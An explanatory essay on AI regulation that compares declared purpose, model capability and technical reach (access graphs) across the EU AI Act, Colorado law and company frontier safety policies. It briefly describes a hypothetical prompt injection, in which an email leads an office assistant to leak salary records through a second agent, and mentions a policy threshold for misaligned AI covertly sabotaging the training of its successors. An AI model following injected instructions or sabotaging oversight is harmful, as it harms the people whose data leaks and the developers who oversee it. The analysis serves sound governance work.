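# Regulating AI deployments by what they can technically reach rather than by their declared purpose

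## Purpose, capability and reach as grounds for regulating an AI deployment

Regulation by reachability is the idea that the strictness of the rules for an AI deployment should depend on the data and tools it can technically access. A deployment here means one installation of a system, with its accounts, settings and connections, used by one organisation. Most AI law instead looks at the use a company declares for its product, while a second body of rules, aimed mainly at the most advanced models, looks at how capable the underlying model is. The three criteria often lead to different conclusions about how strictly to regulate the same deployment.

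The third question matters most for AI agents. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as an AI system that plans, calls external tools and carries out chains of steps with little human involvement. A tool is any outside function that the model can call, such as a database query, an email account, a browser or a code runner. A language model without tools produces text that somebody else has to act on, whereas an agent with a mailbox can send the message itself. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) separates goal autonomy, which stays with the human user, from solution autonomy, which the user hands to the agent. The agent's choice of means then determines which files it opens and which services it contacts.

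In a hypothetical case, a software company sells an office assistant, which the company describes in its documentation as a tool for summarising meetings and drafting email. In one customer's configuration, the assistant can read and send email, run code under a cloud service account (an account that belongs to a program rather than a person), and pass requests to a second agent. That agent handles support tickets and can read the personnel database, which the assistant has no direct permission to access.

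### Three questions about one assistant

The assistant's declared purpose is the use that the vendor states in instructions, marketing and technical documents, so a regulator can learn it from the vendor's paperwork. The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act (the AI Act) calls this the "intended purpose", and the European Commission's *Article 3* page, which reproduces the Act's definitions, defines it by what the provider's documents specify. The provider is whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. The deployer is whoever uses the system under its own authority, except for private, non-professional use. In the example, the software company is the provider and the customer is the deployer. Usage varies, as Reed and colleagues reserve "deployer" for a firm that adapts a model for a particular use, and call the Act's deployer the "user". The Act's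 high-risk rules depend largely on the declared purpose.

Regulators have good reason to ask about an AI system's purpose, because much of the harm depends on what people do with its output. But the provider states that purpose, and a statement such as "summarises meetings and drafts email" does not show that the deployer has connected the system to a ticketing agent.

Long before language models, software could often reach far more than its purpose required. *Paradigm Regained*, a 2003 paper on access control by Miller and Shapiro, uses the card game Solitaire as an example. The game needs to draw in its own window, receive clicks and perhaps save a file. On the operating systems widely used at the time, it ran with all of its user's access, so it could search the user's email and sell what it found without breaking any of the system's rules.

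Regulating by what a model can do leads to capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability, or of a stand-in such as training compute, above which extra duties apply. The AI Act has one for general-purpose models, and Nannini and colleagues give its compute figure as 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of training. Such a threshold suits dangers that a model poses wherever it is deployed. For example, a model that can explain how to build a weapon is dangerous even without access to tools or data. But the threshold treats the office assistant's model the same whether it can access a personnel database or only exchange messages with a user. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) point out in *Regulating AI Agents* that model providers cannot fully anticipate the risks that arise only once a model is placed in a particular agent architecture, tool configuration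 and operating environment.

The remaining ground is reach, meaning what the deployment can get to. *The risk of an AI system*, a contributor's post on the European Commission's Futurium forum and not a Commission position, imagines one model in three settings. In the first it summarises internal notes, in the second it ranks job applications, and in the third it can trigger financial actions in a company's business software. The post concludes that risk emerges from the execution environment. The example only partly supports this, because only the third setting's risk depends on reach. The second differs from the first in what people use the output for, and a ranking tool can discriminate even if it can access only the applications. A rule based on reach alone would therefore miss the second setting, which a rule based on purpose would cover.

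*Mind The Gap* (2026) goes further and criticises the ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, for worrying that an agent's purposes may be "too wide". The paper argues that if an agent gets at more personal data than it needs, a developer has failed to restrict its access, and regulators should look at the developer's decisions on tool permissions and data. This seems right about tools, but the paper also treats the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model, as a strict bound, which seems wrong. Other text in the model's input can override an instruction, but it cannot override a missing permission. In a prompt injection attack, an outsider places text in that input and the model follows it as an instruction. *RATION* (2026), a proposed access-control framework for agents, trusts the user's request and the agent's configuration but assumes that webpages, files and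 tool outputs may carry such text. Under this framework, every email the office assistant receives is untrusted.

### The assistant as an access graph

An access graph is a map of accounts, tools and resources joined by the operations that each can perform on the next. Each arrow in it is a permission, an operation that one party is directly allowed to perform on another. The example needs one more detail, namely what the service account can do; suppose that it can read and write a folder of meeting recordings. The graph then has these arrows:

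- from the assistant to the mailbox: read, send
- from the assistant to the service account: run code
- from the service account to the recordings folder: read, write
- from the assistant to the ticketing agent: make a request and receive the answer
- from the ticketing agent to the personnel database: read

An access path is a chain of such arrows that leads from a system to a resource. Here *a* is the assistant, and (*r*, *o*) is a pair of a resource and an operation on it. The assistant's permissions, *P*(*a*), are the pairs that a single arrow connects *a* to. Its reach, *R*(*a*), is the set of all pairs that any path from *a* leads to, where each intermediary on the path acts on requests from the one before it and the last one holds permission *o* on *r*. A path may have no intermediaries, so *P*(*a*) is always a subset of *R*(*a*).

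For the office assistant, *P*(*a*) holds four pairs: (mailbox, read), (mailbox, send), (service account, run code) and (ticketing agent, request). *R*(*a*) holds those four and three more: (recordings folder, read), (recordings folder, write) and (personnel database, read). The assistant can reach the personnel database even though it has no permissions on it. The pair (personnel database, write) is in neither set, because the ticketing agent can only read the database. The pair (personnel database, read) is in *R*(*a*) only because the ticketing agent sends its answer back to the assistant, which could otherwise cause the agent to look up a salary but would never learn the figure.

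Miller and Shapiro describe the same structure with two people and a password file. Alice may read the file and may talk to Bob. Bob may not read the file, but he can still learn what it says if Alice sends him copies of the text. They call this ability "authority", as opposed to permission. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in their survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, instead use "authority" for the scope of what a party may access, and they stress that a valid permission at one boundary does not establish permission at the next. This second sense concerns what an organisation has allowed. Reach concerns what is technically possible, so the assistant's reach includes the salaries even if everyone in the company agrees that it should not see them.

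A small program in *Object-Capability as a Means of Permission and Authority in Software Systems* (2019) shows how ordinary this is. One object calls a method on a second and thereby changes a third, to which it holds no reference. The program also contains the reverse case, in which an object holds a reference to another but has no way to change it. The paper counts this as permission without authority. Counting permissions operation by operation, as above, removes this mismatch, because a reference that can't be used to change anything contributes no pair for changing anything.

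The graph does not show whether the ticketing agent would actually hand over a salary record, because that depends on how the agent behaves. Miller and Shapiro distinguish a bound based only on the arrangement of permissions from a tighter one that also takes some programs' behaviour into account. Reach as defined here is the first kind. It assumes that every intermediary will do the worst its permissions allow, and it ignores whether the assistant's model is able enough to find the path. Miller and Shapiro write that such a bound yields a reliable "no" or a "maybe". An auditor could reasonably take the salaries off the list after checking a fixed filter that removes them from every answer, but not after finding only a sentence in the ticketing agent's prompt telling it to be discreet.

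Security engineers call this weak spot the confused deputy, which *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) describes as an agent that holds valid credentials and that outsiders trick into misusing them. In the example, an outsider emails the assistant a hidden instruction. The assistant then asks the ticketing agent for a personnel record, the ticketing agent looks it up and replies, and the assistant emails the reply to the outsider, with each step using a permission that somebody had granted on purpose.

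An auditor therefore has to assess the reach set as a whole. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) observes that an agent with permission to read a database and send email can leak the data, and that access control cannot separate harmful uses of the two permissions from innocent ones. The problem is harder to spot in the office assistant because it holds only one of the two permissions itself.

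The standard remedy for excessive access is least privilege, the rule that a system gets only the permissions its task needs. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) lists it among eight design principles. Miller and Shapiro note that it is unclear whether the rule means least permission or least authority, and they illustrate the difference with two Unix commands that serve the same purpose, copying a file. The command `cp foo.txt bar.txt` receives two file names and has to look them up itself, so it needs access to any file the user might name. The command `cat < foo.txt > bar.txt` receives two files that are already open and needs access to nothing else. The office assistant has no permission on the personnel database, so there it already satisfies the rule if the rule means least permission, but it fails if the rule means least authority.

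### What "cannot reach" claims

Suppose the customer cuts the connection to the ticketing agent and says that the assistant cannot reach the personnel database. That claim covers only one configuration over one period. Miller and Shapiro define the state of the access graph as the arrangement of permissions at some instant, and that arrangement changes whenever an administrator adds a tool or widens an account's role. The assistant's reach can grow even if nobody changes the assistant, for example when another team lets the service account query the personnel database.

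Programs can also change permissions. Saltzer and Schroeder ask, "Is there any way that O'Hara could access file X?" Answering this requires checking whether O'Hara has access now, whether O'Hara can change the list of who has access, whether O'Hara can change who may change that list, and so on. For the assistant, this means checking whether the service account can grant itself new roles.

Even if the graph is clean on every day of the period, data from the database can still reach the assistant. Suppose that on Monday the ticketing agent can read the database and the assistant has no connection to the agent. On Tuesday an administrator withdraws the agent's access to the database and then connects the assistant to the agent. No path leads from the assistant to the database on either day, but if the agent kept Monday's results, the assistant can request them on Tuesday. Zhou and Zhang warn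 that a cached result can survive the loss of access to its source. An auditor will miss this route unless the graph includes the stored copy as a separate resource.

A usable claim about a deployment's reach specifies the resource, the operation, the configuration and the dates. It also needs some evidence that the documented configuration was the one in operation. Attestation, in which hardware produces a signed record of the software and settings a machine is running, can provide part of that evidence.

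### The standing of reach in law

Regulating AI deployments by what they can reach is a proposal and a tendency in official guidance, not an established legal doctrine. Legal Theory Blog's *Backer on China's Regulation of Agentic AI in Comparative Perspective* (2026) includes the abstract of a comparison of agentic AI instruments from late 2024 to mid-2026. The abstract lists two as binding legislation, the AI Act and a Japanese statute on promoting AI. Much of the rest consists of recommendations, voluntary frameworks and advisories, including cybersecurity guidance from Australia and its Five Eyes intelligence partners.

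China's government issued a policy framework specifically for AI agents in May 2026, and Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* includes a full translation. The framework sets its regulatory tiers by application scenario and potential impact. It also calls for clear boundaries between decisions reserved for the user, decisions that need the user's authorisation and decisions an agent may take alone, but these permissions are a safeguard and do not affect the tier.

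In the United States, two members of Congress introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act in September 2026. The Office of Congressman Josh Gottheimer's *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (2026) outlines federal standards for keeping an inventory of agents and for allowing, denying or revoking their access. One sponsor, Mike Lawler, wants to know what agents "can access". The bill is not law, and the outline does not vary an organisation's duties according to how much an agent can access.

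Nannini and colleagues argue that under existing European law, a provider's basic compliance task is to make an exhaustive inventory of an agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and affected persons. The provider can use this record of the agent's reach to identify which laws the agent triggers, but connecting to many systems does not by itself make an agent high-risk under the AI Act.

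## Laws that classify AI systems by declared purpose

The EU's AI Act is the most developed law that sets duties according to a system's declared purpose. It bans a few practices and defines a category of high-risk systems. Before selling a high-risk system, providers must manage its risks, write technical documentation and complete a conformity assessment, which is a check against the Act's requirements. Deployers also have duties. A system outside the category is exempt from almost all of these duties, although transparency duties and the separate rules for general-purpose models may still apply. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May, is the most detailed official interpretation of the classification test.

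### The high-risk test

Classification under the EU AI Act starts from a system's intended purpose, which under Article 3(12) includes the specific context and conditions of use. Sales materials and public statements count as evidence of that purpose, as do the instructions and technical documentation. A provider that calls its product a note-taker in the manual but advertises it to recruiters as a way to rank candidates has therefore given it both purposes.

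Article 3(13) defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use outside the intended purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems, including other AI systems. The definition fits agents well, but foreseeable misuse does not by itself make a system high-risk. The provider must assess the risks of such misuse only once the system has been classified as high-risk.

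Article 6(1) is one of two routes by which a system can enter the category, and it covers regulated products such as lifts, toys and medical devices. The European Commission's *Article 6* page gives the wording from before the 2026 amendments. Under that wording, the AI system must be such a product or a safety component of one, and the product must need a third-party conformity assessment.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amends the Act to tie "safety component" more closely to purpose. A component now has a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property. Systems that serve only convenience, user assistance or efficiency fall outside the definition. But a new Article 6(1b) comes close to classifying systems by what they can reach, because it brings back any system whose failure would endanger health and safety,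 whatever the provider calls it. A voice assistant in a lift that could only announce floors would be a convenience feature, but it would probably be a safety component if it could also open the doors.

Article 6(2) covers stand-alone systems, and most office agents that qualify as high-risk will qualify this way. It refers to Annex III, which lists eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and the administration of justice and democratic processes. Only the uses listed within each area count, such as filtering job applications and evaluating candidates under employment. The European Commission calls the intended purpose "the only relevant determinant" of whether a system falls under Annex III. Adding a human reviewer does not remove a system from Annex III. The provider must assess whether the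 system falls under it before the system goes on the market.

Article 6(3) then lets some Annex III systems out again. A provider can claim the exemption if the system does one of four things:

- it performs a narrow procedural task
- it improves the result of a human activity that is already complete
- it detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and does not replace or influence the earlier human assessment without proper human review
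- it performs a preparatory task for an assessment

The exemption never covers profiling, meaning automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as reliability or performance at work. The provider judges for itself whether the exemption applies, documents its reasons and registers the system in an EU database. National market surveillance authorities, which enforce product rules, can review that judgement and fine a provider that misclassified a system to avoid the requirements.

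The European Commission's draft guidelines classify recruitment tools by their influence on the hiring decision. A tool that schedules interviews is exempt, even though it connects to the company's calendars and sends reminders to candidates. A tool that organises the contents of CVs into a searchable database for recruiters is also exempt. A tool that scores applicants' answers and ranks them for interview is high-risk. The scoring tool carries heavier duties than the CV tool, even though it may receive only a few paragraphs of text from each applicant while the CV tool may hold every applicant's personal details.

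### Customers who change the purpose

The provider fixes a system's purpose before sale, so the Act includes a rule for customers who use the system for something else. Under Article 25(1), a deployer or other third party takes on the provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk so that it becomes high-risk.

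If the customer in the office assistant example uses the assistant to shortlist job applicants, Article 25(1) makes the customer the provider of a high-risk system. The article has no effect if the customer instead connects the assistant to the ticketing agent, and through it to the personnel database. The new connection does not change the assistant's purpose, and the rule on substantial modification covers only systems that are already high-risk.

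A customer that becomes a provider needs detailed knowledge of a product that somebody else built. The Act already obliged the first provider to cooperate, and the European Union's amendments to Article 25(2) specify that this includes providing technical documentation sufficient to assess compliance, information about known limitations and failure modes, and "targeted technical access" for purposes such as testing and validation. Technical access here means the new provider's access to the system, not the system's own access to data and tools. The amendments also introduce fines for breaching the duty, which for large companies can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

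The duty does not apply if the first provider has clearly specified that its system must not be changed into a high-risk one. Most vendors of general office software will presumably include this statement, since it is easy to add and helps keep their own product out of the high-risk category. A customer that ignores it then has all of a provider's duties but no right under Article 25(2) to the documentation it needs to fulfil them. A vendor could fairly answer that it should not have to support a use it has refused, and that the customer can buy a different product. That is a good answer to a company that set out to build a recruitment tool cheaply, but a weaker one to a company that noticed only later that its employees had gradually started using an assistant for recruitment.

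### When the rules apply

The high-risk duties do not apply yet. Under the 2024 Act, they were to start on 2 August 2026 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2027 for regulated products. The amendments moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, partly because technical standards were late. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, Europe's standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and the first harmonised standard, on quality management, appeared only in October 2026.

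High-risk systems already on the market before the relevant date are exempt from the rules unless their design changes significantly, though systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Under the European Union's explanatory preamble, the exemption depends on whether the design of that type and model stays unchanged. A provider can leave an agent's design alone for years while customers connect the agent to more tools. If "design" means only what the provider built, a recruitment agent first sold in mid-2027 could gain much more reach and still keep its exemption.

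### How much capability the draft guidelines bring in

The Commission's draft guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but market surveillance authorities will probably start from the draft. The Act set a deadline of 2 February 2026 for the guidelines, so even the draft was more than three months late. Secure Privacy, a compliance vendor, reports that the consultation ran until 23 July and that the Commission plans to adopt the final text by the end of the year. No final version appears to have come out by early December 2026.

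Paragraph 12 of the draft is meant to stop vendors of general assistants from avoiding the high-risk category by being vague about what the product is for. If the provider's materials present a system as broadly applicable, and do not consistently limit its use or exclude high-risk uses, the European Commission will treat those uses as part of its intended purpose. This applies "in particular" where the uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable given the system's functionalities and capabilities. A clause in the terms of service that rules out high-risk uses does not help a provider whose examples or marketing promote them.

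Capability matters less in this test than the wording suggests. Classification depends on how the provider presents the product, and capability is evidence of which uses a vague presentation covers. Under the draft, a very able model that its provider sells, in every document, only for summarising meetings is not high-risk, even if it could rank job applicants perfectly well. A much weaker assistant could be high-risk if its brochure offers help with any office task.

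The European Commission takes a similar approach in a footnote on recruitment, which covers systems for evaluating tenders, some of which come from self-employed people. It does not count such a system as high-risk just because it is "theoretically capable" of evaluating a self-employed person's offer. This exclusion does not apply if using the system amounts in practice to selecting or rejecting the person rather than the proposal.

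Paragraph 12 may still go further than the Act allows. The draft uses "reasonably foreseeable" to help decide what falls within the intended purpose, but Article 3(13) applies that phrase to uses outside it. Article 3(12) limits the intended purpose to what the provider has specified, and a provider could argue in court that it has not specified a use it never mentioned. The Commission's best reply is probably that a brochure offering help with everything does specify recruitment. That reply is convincing for a product with sweeping marketing, but less so for one with hardly any.

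An authority could consider a system's reach under the same paragraph. It could reasonably count a ready-made connector to applicant-tracking software as one of the system's functionalities, and such a connector makes recruitment use much more feasible. The connector would then help show that a vaguely described assistant has a high-risk purpose. It would not change the classification of an assistant whose documents consistently exclude recruitment, even if the connector were switched on.

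The 2026 amendments contain a rule in which capability decides the outcome. Since 2 December 2026 the Act has banned the sale of certain systems that generate sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban covers systems made for that purpose. It also covers any system whose design, training or capabilities make such images a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible result, if the provider lacks adequate safeguards. A provider cannot avoid the rule by changing the system's declared purpose. The lawmakers did not add a similar rule for Annex III.

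### Linked agents as one system

A company could also try to avoid the high-risk category by splitting a system into harmless-looking parts. For example, a recruitment system could use one agent to extract degrees and job titles from CVs, another to compare them with the job description, and a third to send invitations to the applicants who match. The extraction and invitation agents might qualify for the Article 6(3) exemption on their own.

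When several AI systems form part of a larger one and their combined purpose or joint outputs materially influence an individual decision, the European Commission would assess them together. Paragraph 75 treats the whole configuration as a single system, and the parts lose their exemptions. This expressly includes agentic systems that coordinate through linked actions. Paragraph 76 leaves the exemption available for procedural or preparatory functions that are genuinely separable and do not contribute to the decision.

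The draft comes closest to the access graph here, since an authority has to follow the connections between agents to see what they do together. But it follows them only as far as they serve "an intended high-risk purpose". The authority would ignore the office assistant's connection to the ticketing agent, even though it leads to a personnel database, because nobody linked the two agents in order to make decisions about employees.

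Paragraph 90 of the same draft is broader, perhaps by accident. In it, the European Commission withdraws the exemption from a system whose joint outputs influence a decision, and also from any system that belongs to a larger interconnected setup, such as agentic AI. On a literal reading, an interview scheduler would lose its exemption merely by being part of an agentic setup, whatever the setup's purpose. Paragraph 90 lacks paragraph 75's qualification about purpose, so the final version should make clear which rule the Commission intends. The literal reading would make architecture matter for the first time in the Annex III test, though only for systems that already have an Annex III purpose.

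It is also unclear who the provider is when a customer links agents from three vendors. Article 25 suggests that it is the customer, because the customer gave the combination its purpose. The vendors may not know that the combination exists.

### The case for purpose rules

The main argument for classifying by purpose is that the same technology does different harm in different uses. In one of the European Commission's examples, a tool that writes job descriptions from a recruiter's list of tasks and qualifications is exempt, while a tool of the same type that also evaluates CVs against the description and recommends candidates is high-risk. Applicants have much more to fear from the second tool, but the two might run on the same model and read the same folders, which would make them hard to distinguish under a rule based on capability or reach.

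At an automated border gate, a system that compares a traveller's face with the photograph in the passport chip only verifies identity, which the Act leaves outside the high-risk category. If the system also compares the face with a criminal database, it becomes remote biometric identification. Both the system's purpose and the data it consults have changed, so an inspector could discover the change by looking at either. Purpose and reach often change together in systems built for one job, but not in general-purpose agents, which tend to have wide access before anyone has decided what to do with it.

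Purpose rules also let a provider know its duties in advance. The provider writes the purpose down, assesses it once before sale and gets the same classification in every EU country. It could not do this with reach, which differs between customers and changes whenever an administrator edits a role. If a system's classification depended on customers' settings, the provider would have to monitor them all or assume the widest possible reach. This seems the strongest practical objection to replacing purpose with reach in a law about selling products. It is a weaker objection to using reach to set the duties of deployers, who control the settings.

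Annex III is a closed list, which the European Commission defends as a way to spare most systems in the eight areas from unnecessary regulation. Many harmless tools have wide access. A backup program, for example, can read nearly all of a company's files. If wide access alone triggered the full set of high-risk duties, a large share of office software would need a conformity assessment, and authorities would have less time for the systems used to decide who gets a loan.

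### Agents without a stable purpose

Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt object that agents have no stable purpose for such a law to classify. The provider describes the purpose before the product goes on sale, but the user sets a goal months later and may change it every hour. The agent then chooses the steps, which Reed and colleagues call solution autonomy. The Act classifies the system when the provider describes its purpose, but much of what determines the harm comes afterwards.

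Suppose a manager tells the office assistant to clear a backlog of email that includes forty job applications. The assistant sorts the applications by how promising they look and drafts polite refusals to the weakest, which the manager sends without much thought. Forty people have now been through an automated selection process, although the vendor's documents exclude recruitment and the manager never mentioned recruitment to the assistant.

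The Act does not clearly resolve this. Article 25(1) shifts the provider's duties to someone who modifies the system's intended purpose, but it is hard to argue that the manager did so by asking the assistant to tidy an inbox. An authority might find that the company changed the purpose by letting the practice continue, though that argument is weaker for the first occasion than for later ones. The episode fits the definition of reasonably foreseeable misuse quite well, but only providers of high-risk systems have a duty to assess such misuse, and the vendor's exclusions have kept the assistant out of that category.

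The Commission has a partial reply in paragraph 12, which treats an agent for any task as intended for every task, including high-risk ones, unless the provider excludes them. This gives the agent a stable classification, but both of the provider's options have poor results. If the provider excludes nothing, an assistant that mostly drafts email needs the full high-risk treatment. Careful exclusions take the assistant out of the category, though it can still sort job applications as well as before. The draft asks providers to describe limits "clearly, concretely, and coherently" across all their materials. Because this standard applies to documents, a provider can meet it without blocking any of the excluded uses.

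The objection is much weaker for narrow agents. An agent that can only read recruiters' calendars and propose interview times has a purpose as stable as any ordinary program's, largely because it lacks the access to do anything else. This suggests that a declared purpose is a good guide to an agent's behaviour roughly to the extent that the agent's permissions restrict it to that purpose. The Act does not require permissions to match the declared purpose for an agent to stay out of the high-risk category.

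Classifying systems by purpose would miss some harms even if a system's purpose never changed. In the prompt injection case, an outsider's email gets the assistant to obtain a salary record and send it on, even though nobody is using the assistant for anything on the Annex III list. Data protection law applies to the leak, but the possibility of a leak does not affect the assistant's risk class. The 2026 amendments name agentic AI as an emerging technology in a list of codes for the bodies that carry out conformity assessments, and leave the Annex III test unchanged.

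### Colorado's test of actual use

A legislature can regulate by use while relying less on the provider's account of that use. Colorado's Senate Bill 24-205, as enacted in 2024, defined a high-risk system as one that, when deployed, makes a consequential decision or is a substantial factor in making one. Consequential decisions were those that significantly affected a person's access to things such as employment, lending, housing, insurance or health care. An AI system's output was a substantial factor if it assisted in the decision and could change the outcome. Lawmakers have since reopened the statute, so the 2024 text is useful as a drafting model but not as a guide to an employer's current duties in the state.

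Under that definition, the forty job applications would probably count, whatever the vendor's documents excluded, because the assistant's ranking helped decide who was refused and could have changed the result. The drawback is that a vendor cannot be sure of a product's status when selling it, because that status depends partly on what customers do with it. Colorado's wording also shares a limit with the EU's, in that the assistant's ability to reach the personnel database would not make it high-risk under either law, since reading somebody's salary is not a decision about them.

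## Laws and company policies that classify AI by model capability

The EU's high-risk test and Colorado's definition both depend on what people use a system for, so neither can apply until somebody has a use in mind. A rule based on model capability can apply while the model is still in training. Such rules appear in the AI Act's chapter on general-purpose models, in laws in California and New York, and in AI companies' own safety policies. The company policies came first. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, traces them to a policy that the AI company Anthropic published in September 2023. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar policies, and GovAI considers them a foundation for both state laws and the AI Act.

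### Systemic-risk models in the AI Act

General-purpose models, such as large language models, can do many different tasks, and companies build them into many products. European Parliament Research summarises the AI Act as regulating systems according to their risks and general-purpose models according to their capabilities. The strictest model rules cover "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". Providers of these models must assess and reduce large-scale risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025 and enforcement began a year later, well ahead of the postponed high-risk rules.

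The European Commission's *Article 51* page sets out two ways a general-purpose AI model can be classified as having systemic risk under the EU AI Act. The first is to have "high impact capabilities", which the Act presumes if the model's training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations in total. The Commission can also designate a model, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientific experts, if it finds equivalent capabilities or impact.

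A model above 10^25 is presumed to have high-impact capabilities, though its provider can try to show that it lacks them. A model below 10^25 still belongs in the category if benchmarks or other technical evidence show that it has those capabilities.

"High impact" is also a relative term. In a statement accompanying the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the independent experts who chaired the drafting of the EU's code of practice on these duties explain that systemic risk concerns capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The legal category therefore shifts as the best models improve, while the compute threshold stays fixed until the Commission changes it. The chairs had assumed that the rules would cover about 5 to 15 providers. In 2025 they warned that hundreds of models might pass 10^25 within a few years, and suggested raising the threshold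 or adding others based on capability. Article 51 obliges the Commission to amend the threshold when technical progress requires it, but the consolidated text of July 2026 still has 10^25.

### Tools as a ground for designation

The Commission must consider the criteria in Annex XIII when deciding whether to designate a model as posing systemic risk. The list, reproduced in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Annex XIII*, begins with the number of parameters (the numerical values a model learns in training), the quality or size of the training data, and the training compute. Point (e) covers evaluations of what the model can do, including its autonomy and the tools it can access. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* states that autonomy or tool use "can be decisive" for designation. A model trained with fewer than 10^25 operations could therefore be designated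 partly because of its tools.

It is less clear whose tools count. The Commission can fairly easily count a browser and a code runner that the provider sells with the model. It would be odd to count the office assistant's connection to the ticketing agent, because one customer made that connection but the designation would apply to the model everywhere. The natural reading is that point (e) covers the tools that a model typically comes with or that most of its users give it.

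Tool access alone would rarely be enough, because the European Commission's *Recital 111* calls for an overall assessment that also considers training data, scalability and the number of business and end users. A model of ordinary ability with a few well-connected customers would probably not qualify. The Commission could give tool access more weight, because Article 52(4), reproduced in myctrl.tools' *Article 52.4*, lets it specify and update the annex's criteria through delegated acts, a form of secondary legislation.

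### Tool access in the Code of Practice

The code of practice is a voluntary way for model providers to meet their duties. As of October 2026, according to European Parliament Research, the Commission had not requested any harmonised standards for general-purpose models. The Commission points providers to the code instead. Following the code does not give providers the legal presumption of compliance that following a harmonised standard would.

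The Safety and Security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice applies to systemic-risk models "and not AI systems", but providers who sign it agree to consider the software around the model as far as they can reasonably foresee it. The Future of Life Institute's copy lists capabilities, propensities (a model's tendencies, such as deceiving people) and affordances as separate sources of risk. Affordances are roughly what a model's configuration and surroundings allow it to do. The ability to use tools counts as a capability and access to them as an affordance, so a model that is very good at operating a browser lacks the affordance until someone connects one. The chapter also lists access to other AI systems and to critical infrastructure, the level of human oversight, and the way the provider releases the model. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* describes the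 attention to affordances as going beyond what companies did before.

The chapter also uses the word "reach", calling some risks "reach-dependent". There, "reach" appears to mean how widely a model spreads through the market rather than which databases a deployment can open, since the same passage deals with effects at scale.

Providers must evaluate a model under conditions that match its expected use, including equivalent tool access, and must consider both planned integrations and those they know about for similar models. For example, a provider that expects customers to run its model as a coding agent can't test it only in a chat window.

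A model's access to tools also affects what its provider must report. Before releasing a model, the provider sends the EU's AI Office a Model Report that explains why the risks are acceptable and under what conditions that explanation would no longer hold. The provider must update the report when something materially undermines the explanation, and the chapter gives "access to additional tools" as an example. If the provider makes such a change deliberately, it must finish the update and a new risk assessment before putting the changed model on the market.

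If the company that trained the office assistant's model adds a built-in code runner, it may well need a new assessment before release. But if an administrator at the customer connects the assistant to the ticketing agent, the model provider will probably never know. The chapter requires the provider to describe how the model fits into AI systems only insofar as it "is aware of such information". A leak of salary records is also not closely related to the four risks that every provider must examine: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, large-scale cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

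Even for those risks, tool access need not change a model's tier. Providers set their own risk tiers, which they must define by capabilities, and they may add propensities, risk estimates or other suitable metrics. Tool access informs the estimate of how dangerous a model is, but providers can leave it out of their tier definitions.

Models that are "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one can skip independent external evaluation, but this exemption has a related gap. To qualify, a model must score no higher than the earlier one on relevant benchmarks, apart from immaterial differences, and the provider must know of no difference in capabilities, propensities or safety mitigations that would materially raise the risk. That list omits affordances, which usually appear in the chapter alongside capabilities and propensities. The gap is probably small, because a provider also loses the exemption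 if it foresees a materially different risk scenario or has other reasonable grounds for concern. But a provider might not look very hard for such risks when it adds many new tools to an old model.

### Frontier safety policies

A frontier safety policy states which AI abilities a company would consider dangerous and what it will do when a model acquires them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, 8 July 2026) calls its triggers "capability or usage" thresholds. The threshold for known chemical and biological weapons depends on ability alone. It covers AI systems that could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use weapons with the potential for catastrophic damage. Anthropic's response includes classifiers that block dangerous exchanges, continual testing for ways to bypass them, and security for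 the model's weights (its learned parameters). It also includes access controls, which determine which trusted users are exempt from the classifiers but don't restrict which data the model can read.

Another threshold in the same policy comes much closer to regulating by reach. It covers high-stakes settings where AI systems are misaligned, meaning that they pursue goals their developers did not intend. A system crosses the threshold if people rely on it heavily, it has "extensive access to sensitive assets", and it is at least moderately able to act autonomously and covertly, so that it could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely. The same model can therefore be above the threshold in one setting and below it in another. Anthropic expects the threshold to apply first inside major AI companies, where a system could tamper with the training of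 its successors.

Once a system crosses this threshold, the company commits to publishing reports on the system's capabilities, its monitoring and the overall risk. It recommends that all developers make a strong argument that their systems will not carry out such sabotage, probably supported by internal compartments, restrictions and code review. It expects to meet that standard itself but does not guarantee it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) assesses internal and external use separately. It argues that the kinds of misalignment the company already knows about, or that appear only in particular contexts, are less likely to cause a catastrophe through customers' use than through the company's own. The office assistant would not come near this threshold, because a leaked personnel file is serious for the people in it but does not raise the odds of a global catastrophe.

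The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets "High" and "Critical" capability thresholds. A model is High in cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. Before deploying such a model, OpenAI must have safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm. A Critical model also needs safeguards during development. The thresholds are based on what a model can do, and deployment conditions matter mostly afterward, when OpenAI judges its safeguards. These can include limiting sensitive capabilities to trusted users.

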